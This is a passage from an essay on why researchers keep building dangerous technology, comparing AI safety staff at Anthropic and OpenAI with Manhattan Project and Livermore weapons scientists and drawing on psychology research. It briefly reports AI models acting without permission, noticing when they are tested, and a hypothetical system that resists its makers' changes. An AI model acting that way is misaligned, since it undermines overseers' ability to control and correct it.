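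This looks like the example above, with heavier losses. But some of those people may have left for better jobs, and several kept working on safety elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The clearest result of the publicity was that OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise it.

### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards, including defences against people using AI to make biological weapons. He announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 by publishing a letter he had sent to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises that went beyond AI and bioweapons. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. He planned to return to Britain and stay out of public view for a while, and perhaps to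 study poetry.

That sentence about values comes close to describing moral distress, but Sharma did not name a decision he thought was wrong. He also wrote warmly about his colleagues and said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. A reader can't tell from the letter whether the company had done something that troubled him or whether he wanted a different life, and both may be true.

The letter had more than a million views within a day, and newspapers in several countries covered it, often mentioning the poetry in the headline. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Attention soon faded, perhaps because the letter contained no specific charge that a journalist or legislator could follow up.

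About two weeks after Sharma's departure, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to stop training a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate, as *Time* reported. A company takes months to rewrite such a policy, so a change this soon, in either direction, should not be attributed to his departure. The timing does show that losing a senior safety researcher was not enough to make Anthropic reconsider.

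### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's exit was different because he had spent three years researching model training rather than safeguards. When he resigned on 7 September 2026, he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

He thought that people at OpenAI had not properly taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. He worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without much human help. Anthropic was reportedly weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach 2 trillion dollars, so giving up any shares he had not yet earned would be expensive.

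*Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the posts were viewed millions of times and that hundreds of commentators responded, some with alarm and some with doubt. Gold and colleagues trace much of the attention to Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee who publicly confirmed what Coxon had written about colleagues' fears. Coxon was fairly junior, and readers might have dismissed him as one anxious young man if no current employee had backed him up. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's confirmation from inside the company worked better together than either would have alone.

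Two members of Congress responded within about a day. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, who had already introduced a bill of her own, called on Congress to act. Sanders's "soon" suggests he had been planning his bill before Coxon resigned. The posts gave both of them a good occasion to speak, but that is a much smaller effect than causing a law.

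Other events also had people talking about AI the week Coxon resigned. The day before his resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. The day after the resignation, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Millions of views are good evidence that Coxon reached a large audience, but nobody can say how much of the wider alarm he caused.

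The companies' conduct is even harder to connect to Coxon. Anthropic responded on 9 September that the industry should find a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models, but it had been asking for something similar since June. Nolan reports that both companies had already taken steps, partly because of the July letter, to pause training while they investigated cases of their models acting without permission. Coxon may have added to the pressure for the slowdown Anthropic announced in September, but so did the Hugging Face break-in and the July letter, and his influence cannot be separated from theirs.

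Some other changes would have happened without Coxon. The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale would have to mention the risk of extinction if the company believed in it. Such a disclosure would be weak evidence of Coxon's influence, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks anyway. Since at least June, the White House had been working on a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. On 28 August, ten days before the resignation, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

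Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Anyone could call for different conditions without resigning, though Nolan presents the question as a call to follow Coxon's lead. Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, agreed with much of what Coxon said and stayed.

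## How builders justify staying

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. When Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone, Hubinger publicly agreed. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought existing models posed little risk, Nairobi Law Monthly reported, but worried about models that might soon improve themselves.

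Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a post that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He wrote that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes his work "will reduce the chance" of extinction.

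Their fears are not unusual in the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

Newport was appalled, and wrote that the Anthropic researchers had declared "no interest in stopping". That is unfair to Marks, who wrote in his thread that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". But both men believe their industry may kill everyone, and they still work in it. Psychologists have two well-known theories of how people live with such a conflict between belief and action.

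### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they do. Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, thought that people try to get rid of this discomfort and often find it easier to change a belief than a habit. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer can quit, or he can decide that the evidence is weak or that smoking keeps his weight down.

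A researcher who thinks both "I am a decent person" and "my work may help to kill everyone" can leave. She can also keep doing the same work and lower her estimate of the danger, find a benefit that outweighs it, or stop thinking about it.

In the classic experiment, published by Festinger and James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on very dull tasks and then told the next student that the tasks were fun. The experimenters paid some of them $1 for the lie and others $20. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students paid $1 needed another reason and so came to believe what they had said.

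Later researchers varied how free people felt instead of how much they earned. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran the largest test so far, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). The experimenters had some students write arguments for raising their own tuition fees, reminding half of them that they could refuse and simply telling the other half to begin. A third group wrote about something else. If Festinger was right, the students who felt free to refuse should have moved furthest towards supporting higher fees, because they had no one else to blame for what they wrote.

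| What students wrote | Reminded that they could refuse? | Average rise in support for higher fees |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for higher fees | Yes | 1.00 |
| Arguments for higher fees | No | 0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics | Yes | 0.47 |

Students who got the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made almost no difference to their opinions. The standardised effect was 0.02, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. Writing the arguments had an effect of 0.31. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 62% of the students who argued for higher fees moved further than the average student who wrote about something else.

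The theory's defenders replied that even the students without the reminder felt fairly free, so they too may have felt dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replication team's response, notes that nine earlier studies found the expected effect even though their "unfree" participants felt freer still. It also lists about a hundred earlier experiments. Most had fewer than 25 people per group, and none had a plan registered in advance. The experiment the replication team had chosen to repeat had ten people per group.

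Sleegers and colleagues tested only one kind of experiment, so they do not think they disproved cognitive dissonance theory, but they worry that nothing could. If a person changes her mind, that counts as reducing dissonance, and if she doesn't, she may have reduced it by deciding that the matter was trivial. Anyone who looks for dissonance in a physicist's memoirs has the same problem.

Later evidence also contradicts a founding case of cognitive dissonance theory. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger and two co-authors reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when neither came, the group believed more strongly and began to seek converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, found that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. According to The Debrief's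 *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he used newspapers of the time, one of the researchers' own notes and evidence about the members' later lives.

People who argue for a position tend to move towards it, whether or not they chose to argue for it. A lab employee who spends a month writing a public defence of her company's safety plan may end up more confident in the plan than the evidence warrants, even if her manager assigned the task.

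Hubinger and Marks do not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which people who stay come to think the danger is small. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Perhaps Anthropic attracted worried people from the start and promoted them. Hubinger and Marks could still have eased their discomfort by coming to believe that they do good there, and that belief might be true.

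### Eight ways to feel better about the work

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes eight habits of thought that let people act against their own standards "without feeling distressed" (Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues, *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions*, 2022). Statements by nuclear and AI builders illustrate most of them. Several of these statements appear in Griffin, Green and Welie's *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024), a study based on interviews with 40 developers.

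Three of the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement change how people see the act itself. Moral justification presents it as serving a higher purpose. A deep learning specialist told Griffin about colleagues who questioned whether it was ethical to hold a model back when "it could be out in the world to save lives". Euphemistic labelling gives the act a milder name. People at Los Alamos called the bomb "the gadget", although they did so partly for secrecy. A clearer example is a robotics researcher in Griffin's study who looked for ways to word a grant proposal so that robots would seem to complement workers instead of replacing them.

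Advantageous comparison means justifying an act by comparing it with something worse. In his late 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined the AI industry with and without his new employer and wrote, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case."

Builders can also feel less responsible by attributing responsibility to whoever gave the order or will make the decision, which is called displacement of responsibility. Edward Teller declined to sign Leo Szilard's petition in July 1945, writing to him that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a say in how to use it. Builders can also blame a machine. One of Griffin's interviewees had worked on a bank's credit model that lent much less to women than to men. The boss replied, "Ah, it is what it is." The developer raised their hands and said the accepted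 explanation at that bank was "It's the algorithm."

Responsibility diffuses when so many people contribute to a technology that none of them feels answerable for it. Among prominent builders, Geoffrey Hinton came closest to expressing this when he told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. He was saying that he was replaceable, not that he shared the responsibility, but the comfort is much the same. By calling it an excuse, he also showed that he didn't fully believe it.

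Builders can also justify staying by ignoring or playing down the harm. General Groves, an engineer by training, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that doctors considered radiation "a very pleasant way to die". By then, Japanese doctors had watched radiation patients bleed and waste away for weeks.

The last two mechanisms concern the victims. Dehumanisation means seeing them as less than human, and attribution of blame means believing they brought the harm on themselves. Neither has a clear example among the builders in this history. President Truman defended the bombing in a letter of August 1945 by writing that one has to treat a beast as a beast, but he used the weapon and did not build it. The closest example of blame is a remark by one of Griffin's developers that when social media platforms leave misinformation up, "the onus is on the consumer to just deal with it", though this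 sounds more like a complaint than an excuse. AI builders who fear extinction would find either mechanism hard to use, because they and their children would be among the victims.

A statement can fit one of these patterns and still be true. Teller's view that the public should decide about weapons is a respectable democratic principle, and Carlsmith's comparison is an ordinary way to judge whether an organisation does more good than harm. A list of excuses is useful for choosing which claims to check, but the reader still has to check whether they are true.

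### Does disengagement predict what people do?

Researchers measure moral disengagement with questionnaires, and people who agree more strongly with the statements get higher scores. *From Citizenship Pressure to Pro-Group Unethical Behavior* includes a statement from a workplace version, that people should escape blame for questionable acts when they were "just doing what an authority figure told them to do".

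People who score higher on moral disengagement tend to behave worse. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014), in *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth*, pooled 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found a correlation of 0.28 with aggression. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying*, with 38,425 participants, reports a correlation of 0.34 with cyberbullying. *Do ethics matter?* reports a correlation of −0.34 between disengagement and helpful acts at work that the job doesn't require. These links are about as strong as the one between moral distress and exhaustion among nurses. Disengagement accounts for 8 to 12 per cent of the differences in conduct.

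The most relevant research concerns unethical acts that people commit to help their employer, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 samples with 20,957 people and found that both moral disengagement and strong identification with the organisation were associated with such acts. An employee who loves the company and believes in its mission may therefore be more likely to commit them than a cynical one.

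Hardly any of this research is about technologists. *The Dark Web of Machiavellianism and Psychopathy* surveyed IT workers and found that the most manipulative ones morally disengaged most, and that men did so more than women. It did not examine what the workers who disengaged went on to do.

The cyberbullying studies were also all correlational, so they cannot show whether teenagers' excuses lead them to bully or come afterward. For builders, it is unclear what counts as misconduct in the first place. Nearly everyone agrees that bullying is wrong, but people who have thought hard about AI disagree over whether a safety researcher should work at Anthropic, and a high score on a measure of excuse-making could not settle that disagreement.

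### Oppenheimer's two answers

One of the most quoted justifications in the history of the bomb is in the Scientific Panel's reply of June 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues advised direct military use of the bomb, but claimed no special competence in political and military problems.

The claim about competence is partly right, because a physics degree doesn't qualify anyone to decide how to end a war. But if the panel's members had taken it seriously, they would have described what a demonstration could look like and left the choice to others. Oppenheimer had also gone well beyond physics the month before, when the committee choosing Japanese cities to bomb met in his office at Los Alamos. The argument from competence counted against the scientists who objected to the plan, while those who agreed with it kept giving advice. Franck's group had avoided that objection by writing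 simply as citizens.

Oppenheimer gave the other justification in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether to take away his security clearance. One charge was that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, which he had advised against in 1949. He explained that the early designs had been poor and that the one Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 was much better. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded technically. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb, and that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

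Oppenheimer's description of Los Alamos is fairly accurate, because most of the scientists put off arguing about the bomb until after the Trinity test. But he was wrong that nobody had objected. Rotblat had left the project, and Oppenheimer himself had gone to Wilson's meeting and persuaded the physicists to keep working.

Oppenheimer's remark that the hydrogen bomb design was "technically sweet" is a poor justification for changing his mind about building it. An elegant design is no safer to use than a clumsy one. He also said that people argue about what to do with such a design only after it has succeeded, but by then the weapon exists and belongs to the government, and the builders have lost their main source of influence, the ability to withhold labour. He could have given the better reason that if Americans had found a design that worked, Soviet physicists could probably find it too.

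At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer was answering people who suspected that his scruples had delayed the hydrogen bomb, so he had every reason to present himself as a man who got on with the job. In 1947, before a friendlier audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had said that physicists had "known sin".

Some later researchers also justified building first and arguing later. Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" work when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but he had stopped by 2023. The robotics researcher in Griffin's study wanted to concentrate on the science until the technology worked well, and "then we can re-engineer it to make it more ethical". That plan could be sensible for a warehouse robot, which engineers can recall and change, but it would not work for a system that could stop its makers from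 changing it.

### How weapons work came to feel ethical at Livermore

Oppenheimer's generation built the bomb in a hurry, but their successors made careers of weapons work and needed reasons for staying that would last thirty years. *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's account of his research into those reasons. Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco before he moved in the late 1980s to Livermore, California, the site of one of America's two main weapons design laboratories. He could not enter the classified areas, so he went to local churches, got to know employees and interviewed them.

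The weapons scientists Gusterson met had mixed political views, though he had expected conservative hawks. Some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, and many were active in their churches. Few had wanted to design weapons when they were students. They came for the equipment, the pay and the interesting physics, or to get away from the competition of university life.

Newcomers learned to be weapons scientists in stages. They first waited in an unclassified part of the laboratory, often for months, while security officers investigated them. Once they had a clearance, they began work that they could not describe to their husbands or wives. Secrecy made them feel trusted and important, and it also meant that they could discuss the work in detail only with colleagues, who had mostly made up their minds about it already.

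Designers competed for a place in the schedule of underground nuclear tests in Nevada and might spend more than a year preparing a single explosion. A designer whose device performed as predicted gained standing among the others. Gusterson compares the tests to rituals and argues that each success gave the scientists a feeling of mastery, and with it confidence that people could control nuclear weapons.

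The scientists' justifications depended on a belief in deterrence. They thought that nuclear weapons existed to prevent a war and that nobody would ever use them if they worked properly. For a designer who believed this, making the weapons reliable was both the job and the ethical thing to do.

Robert Jay Lifton was a psychiatrist who had interviewed Hiroshima survivors and Nazi doctors. In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), he and the sociologist Eric Markusen argued that weapons scientists protect themselves through "psychic numbing", a reduced capacity to feel. On this view, a designer's calm is a symptom of numbing. He knows what the weapon would do to a city but has cut that knowledge off from his emotions, as some German professionals did under the Nazis. Lifton and Markusen said clearly that designing a deterrent is not the same as committing genocide, but they thought the psychology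 was similar.

Gusterson thought that the laboratory had taught its scientists what to feel, and he rejected the idea that they were repressing other feelings. He didn't think his own side's feelings were simply natural either. Activists had learned to be terrified of the bomb, partly at meetings where speakers described in detail what it would do to their own city.

Gusterson could observe how people talked, whom they trusted and what order they learned things in, but not what a designer felt in private. He also met mainly people who had stayed, since those who could not accept the work had left or never applied. Lifton and Markusen relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and strategic writing, which can suggest what people may feel but not show. But a designer who is numb and one who sincerely believes that deterrence works will both sound calm, so published statements aren't enough to tell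 them apart.

Theodore Taylor's late change of mind fits both Lifton's account and Gusterson's. Lifton could say that Taylor's feelings returned once he had to study the damage bombs do, and Gusterson could say that Taylor had left the community that made the work feel right. Researchers could try to tell the theories apart by following designers before and after they leave. If designers were numb, their feelings should have been blunted at home as well as at work, but the scientists Gusterson studied don't seem to have been like that.

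Gusterson's account is the more uncomfortable one for an AI lab, because it implies that thoughtful people can be kept building dangerous technology. A company can keep them busy, surround them with colleagues who have already decided the work is justified, and reward good work. It does not need to recruit unfeeling people or hide the danger from them.

### What AI developers told interviewers

No anthropologist has published a study of a frontier AI lab that is comparable to Gusterson's work. The closest evidence comes from shorter interviews with AI developers. Between February and October 2022, Griffin and her colleagues interviewed 40 developers, 19 of them women, for about 45 minutes each. The developers came from every inhabited continent and worked in health care, universities, finance, technology companies and elsewhere.

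In the previous five years, 27 of the 40 had been unsure what was ethically right while working with a data set or model. When Griffin asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned managers and 9 said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, though researchers have counted nearly a hundred codes for AI.

Moral distress was rarer than uncertainty. Only four developers described knowing the right course and being unable to take it, and three of them had left their team or company because of it. That share is much higher than the share of Brazilian health workers who had at least considered leaving, but with a sample of four, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

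The developer who stayed had worked through other ethical problems with the same team and found it a good experience. This seems a sound reason to stay, because it is based on something that had happened. But the developer also feared that employers would blacklist anyone who broke the company's rules, and that fear could also have made staying attractive.

Several developers said they had no room to think about ethics. One said that most of their attention went on "just getting anything to work, any of the time". A similar absorption in the work kept doubts away at Los Alamos. The developers did not try to justify staying, because the question did not come up.

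In a later article, *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin and colleagues draw on existing interview studies to assess whether developers' usual excuses are good ones. They consider the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when hundreds of people each build a small part of a system. They conclude that this does not excuse developers, and that developers mostly agree, since they see themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions cover. But developers lack a professional community that would examine their choices. A surgeon with doubts can consult colleagues at other hospitals who know the profession's standards, while a developer may have only the people on the same project, who want to finish it.

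In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) starts from the idea that developers often face reasonable arguments on both sides. She interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT made the technology famous. In Jameton's terms, she studies moral dilemmas rather than moral distress. If ambivalence is normal, many developers who give reasons for staying have picked one side of a question they find hard and are not hiding guilt.

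Ambivalence also makes rationalization easier. When the arguments are evenly balanced, a person can choose the comfortable side without believing anything false. None of these studies could show whether people had done this, because an interviewer can't observe how someone arrived at the reason they give.

### Three tests for a reason

A sound reason for staying and a rationalization can use the same words. Three questions help test whether the reason still holds when circumstances change.

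A builder's reason for staying is less likely to be a rationalization if they gave it before joining the project. Once they have joined, friends, a salary and an unfinished problem all make it easier to find reasons to continue. A later reason may still be good, since circumstances change. But when a builder's reasons keep changing and the conclusion is always to continue, those reasons are probably not why they stay.

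A builder's reason for staying can name evidence that would make them leave, as in "I will stay unless the company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests." "I will stay as long as I'm doing some good" names no such evidence, because almost any week's work does some good. Without a named condition, alarming events can become routine. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models noticing when they are being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact" of working with them.

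Naming a condition isn't enough if the person or company that named it can change it later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise about safeguards. An individual can do this more easily, because nobody else has to know the condition existed.

To test whether her reason for staying would hold without the pay and prestige, a researcher can ask herself if she would do the same job for the same purpose on a civil servant's salary, with nobody impressed by her employer's name. She could also make the test real by giving up her shares.

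| Reason for building | Given beforehand? | Names what would end the work? | Holds without pay and prestige? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat: the Allies must be able to deter a German bomb | Yes, before he joined | Yes, the end of the German threat | Yes, since he gave up his place on the project |
| Wilson's meeting: the new United Nations must know about the bomb | No, only as the German threat faded | Only by implication, and nobody acted on it | Unclear, because the physics was its own reward |
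| Oppenheimer: the design was technically sweet | No, he gave it three years after the design | No | No, because the pleasure of the work is the reason |

A flattering reason can pass the tests if a person chose it years in advance, and a good one can fail if she never wrote it down. The tests also don't measure whether a reason is true. Rotblat, for example, passed all three, although Germany was never close to having a bomb.

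### "I can do more good inside"

Worried AI staff most naturally justify staying by saying that they can make the technology safer from inside, and Marks's reason for working at Anthropic is a version of this. The best case for it assumes that companies will keep training powerful models whoever resigns, so if all the worried staff left, people who weren't worried would make the decisions about those models. Some safety research also needs access to the newest models, which outsiders get late or not at all. An insider can catch a dangerous behaviour before release, show it to people who would not believe a theoretical argument, and help write the rules that other companies copy.

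Insiders can also make a warning more credible, as Hubinger did for Coxon's warning. Someone can also do good work at a company that does more harm than good. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but even if he believed the opposite, that alone would not settle whether he should work there, because he knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he trusts less.

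Carlsmith argues that the only viable defence of building superintelligence with present knowledge is that someone else would build it anyway. He does not think benefits such as medical advances justify it. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future, and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or contributing to that. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

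He also states the main objection well. Someone who joins an institution strengthens, by default, whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm unless their own work counteracts it. The objection is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Marks studies how to oversee models. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so he would have found it harder to say that his daily work reduced the risk.

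Another weakness is that nobody can calculate whether staying does more good than harm. Suppose a researcher's safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average. Suppose her presence also helps the company move faster, which raises the chance by 0.0005 points and causes 40,000 deaths on average. On balance, she saves 40,000 lives, and staying looks heroic. If she has the two numbers the wrong way round, staying causes 40,000 more deaths than it prevents. She can't measure either number, so she could easily choose estimates that justify keeping her job.

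Carlsmith does fairly well on the first test. He had written publicly about the dangers of AI for years, and he published his reasons for joining Anthropic before he started there. But he had already accepted the job, so the post is weaker evidence than one written before the offer would have been.

He does less well on the second test. He names one condition clearly, saying he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if working at Anthropic stops him from writing what he wants in public. He also says he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, but he doesn't say what would lead him to that conclusion. He expects that if he leaves, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. Neither Hubinger nor Marks named a condition in his September posts, though those posts were short replies to a colleague, not full accounts of why they stay.

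Carlsmith planned to live so that he would be comfortable quitting or seeing Anthropic's shares lose their value, but he admitted that his pay might still bias him. A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that he had pledged half of his shares to charity and couldn't remember ever thinking about them when he argued for something that would cost the company money. A third person pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

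The third person was right, but so was the employee, who said that a person's social and professional surroundings probably distort judgement far more than shares do. He thought that just deciding to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had perhaps ten times the effect. Gusterson found something similar at Livermore. Friends are also harder for an employee to give up than shares.

Coxon is the only person here who put the pay test into practice. He resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that those who stayed did so for money. He did not claim to have seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he did tell Axios that "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

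The argument for staying is strongest for people whose own work reduces the danger, who can speak freely, and who have told someone else what would make them leave. It also depends on what the company does when caution becomes expensive. Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He does not say how anyone would recognise that time, and an employee who has not decided in advance how to recognise it could find the argument for staying convincing every year as the models become more dangerous.

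## When fear speeds the work up

The one defence Joe Carlsmith offers for building superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway. Physicists made the same argument about the atomic bomb in 1939 and 1940. They were also so afraid of the weapon that they wanted their own side to have it first, so they hurried.

### The warnings of 1939 and 1940

On 2 August 1939, Einstein signed a letter telling Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that one of them, carried by boat, could destroy a whole port. The evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and a senior official's son, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, faster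 research and a supply of ore, but not for a bomb. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which approved $6,000 for materials.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working at the University of Birmingham, made the case for building a bomb. They calculated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. The true figure for a bare sphere is roughly 50 kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry.

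Their memorandum to the British government argued in steps:

1. Nothing could withstand the weapon.
2. Its radiation would kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.
3. They had no information that Germany was working on it, but the theory was in print, so Germany might be.
4. No shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with another.
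5. Britain should therefore start as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

The second step includes the moral objection, but the objection does not change the conclusion, because a bomb kept only as a threat would kill nobody. The third step is the weakest, because Frisch and Peierls treated a lack of news from Germany as a reason to hurry. Germany would keep such a project secret, so a lack of news could never have reassured them.

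Peierls looked for evidence of a German crash programme. In his memoir *Bird of Passage* (1985), he describes going through German universities' lecture lists and finding most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. That suggested there was no such programme. The check was clever but not decisive, and with so much at stake, stopping work because of it would have been rash.

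The memorandum led to a British committee, code-named MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its report helped persuade the Americans to begin a serious effort. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and left their physicists with a small reactor project. General Groves took over the American programme the same year, so the Allies had no serious competitor for most of the time they were working on the bomb.

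### After the German threat had gone

Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, followed the armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In late November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that Weizsäcker had left behind in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having one. Groves wanted more proof, which Alsos supplied in April 1945 when it found the Germans' unfinished reactor and most of their uranium.

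Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer how wonderful it was that the Germans had no bomb, because now America would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it was going to use it.

The officer understood the government better than Goudsmit did. In May 1943 the project's military committee had already discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. The discovery in Strasbourg removed many scientists' reason for building the bomb, but by then the men who controlled it had other reasons.

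The work did not slow down either. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never tried harder to speed up than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. The new aims had their own deadlines. The Army planned to invade Japan in November, and Groves wanted a test before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July.

Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. He couldn't have known that in 1939, and his warning was reasonable on the evidence he had. But the Manhattan Project had no arrangement for reconsidering once the evidence changed. Rotblat reconsidered on his own and had to lie about why he was leaving.

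### Bethe and Fermi change course

Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi both opposed the Super in 1949 but later worked on it. Fermi had stated his opposition in the minority statement attached to the advisory committee's report.

Edward Teller tried to recruit Bethe that October, and Bethe was tempted. He talked it over with his friends Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek, who were also physicists. They agreed that after a war with hydrogen bombs, even one that America won, the world would not be the one they wanted to preserve. Bethe turned Teller down. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the United States to pledge never to use the weapon first.

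Bethe started to help after the Korean War began in June. At first he hoped to show that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which would have meant that the Russians couldn't build one either. That hope ended in 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Bethe then reasoned that the Russians could find it too.

In a 1968 magazine interview he gave two more reasons: somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and at Los Alamos he might still have some influence in favour of disarmament. It had all seemed logical, he said, but "sometimes I wish I were a more consistent idealist". In 1954 he had told the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that he still had inner troubles. These may have been moral residue. They didn't stop him working in the early 1950s, but they may have lasted. In 1995, at 89, he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons.

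Fermi changed his position less than it appears. He said at the same hearing that he had thought it would be easier to outlaw a weapon that did not yet exist, and "failing that, one should with considerable regret go ahead". He returned to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, where he and Ulam calculated that Teller's original design would probably fizzle out.

Fermi, like Rotblat, had a condition. Rotblat left when his was no longer met, while Fermi's allowed him to start work on the Super. The United States never tried to outlaw the Super, since nobody put Fermi's pledge to Moscow, yet Fermi seems to have treated Truman's decision to go ahead as proof that a ban had failed.

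### Teller's case for building

Teller thought the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whatever America did. The physics was open to anyone, and the Soviet atomic test in 1949 had come sooner than most Americans expected. He also thought the democracies would be at Stalin's mercy if the Soviet Union alone had the bomb. His mother and sister still lived in Budapest, where he had grown up and communists now ruled. In March 1950 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that physicists should return to weapons work, because "hydrogen bombs will not produce themselves".

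Teller's fear was sincere, but it doesn't explain why he started working on a fusion weapon. Fermi had suggested the idea to him in 1941, and Teller was so taken with it that at wartime Los Alamos, when the Soviet Union was an ally, he neglected his assigned calculations for the fission bomb. He had wanted to build the Super for years before the Soviet bomb became his best argument for it.

He was right about the Soviet programme, though. Andrei Sakharov joined a group working on a hydrogen bomb in Moscow in the summer of 1948, a year and a half before Truman's announcement. Spies' reports to the Soviet government about Teller's early research had helped to start that work. In this respect each side was partly responsible for what it feared in the other.

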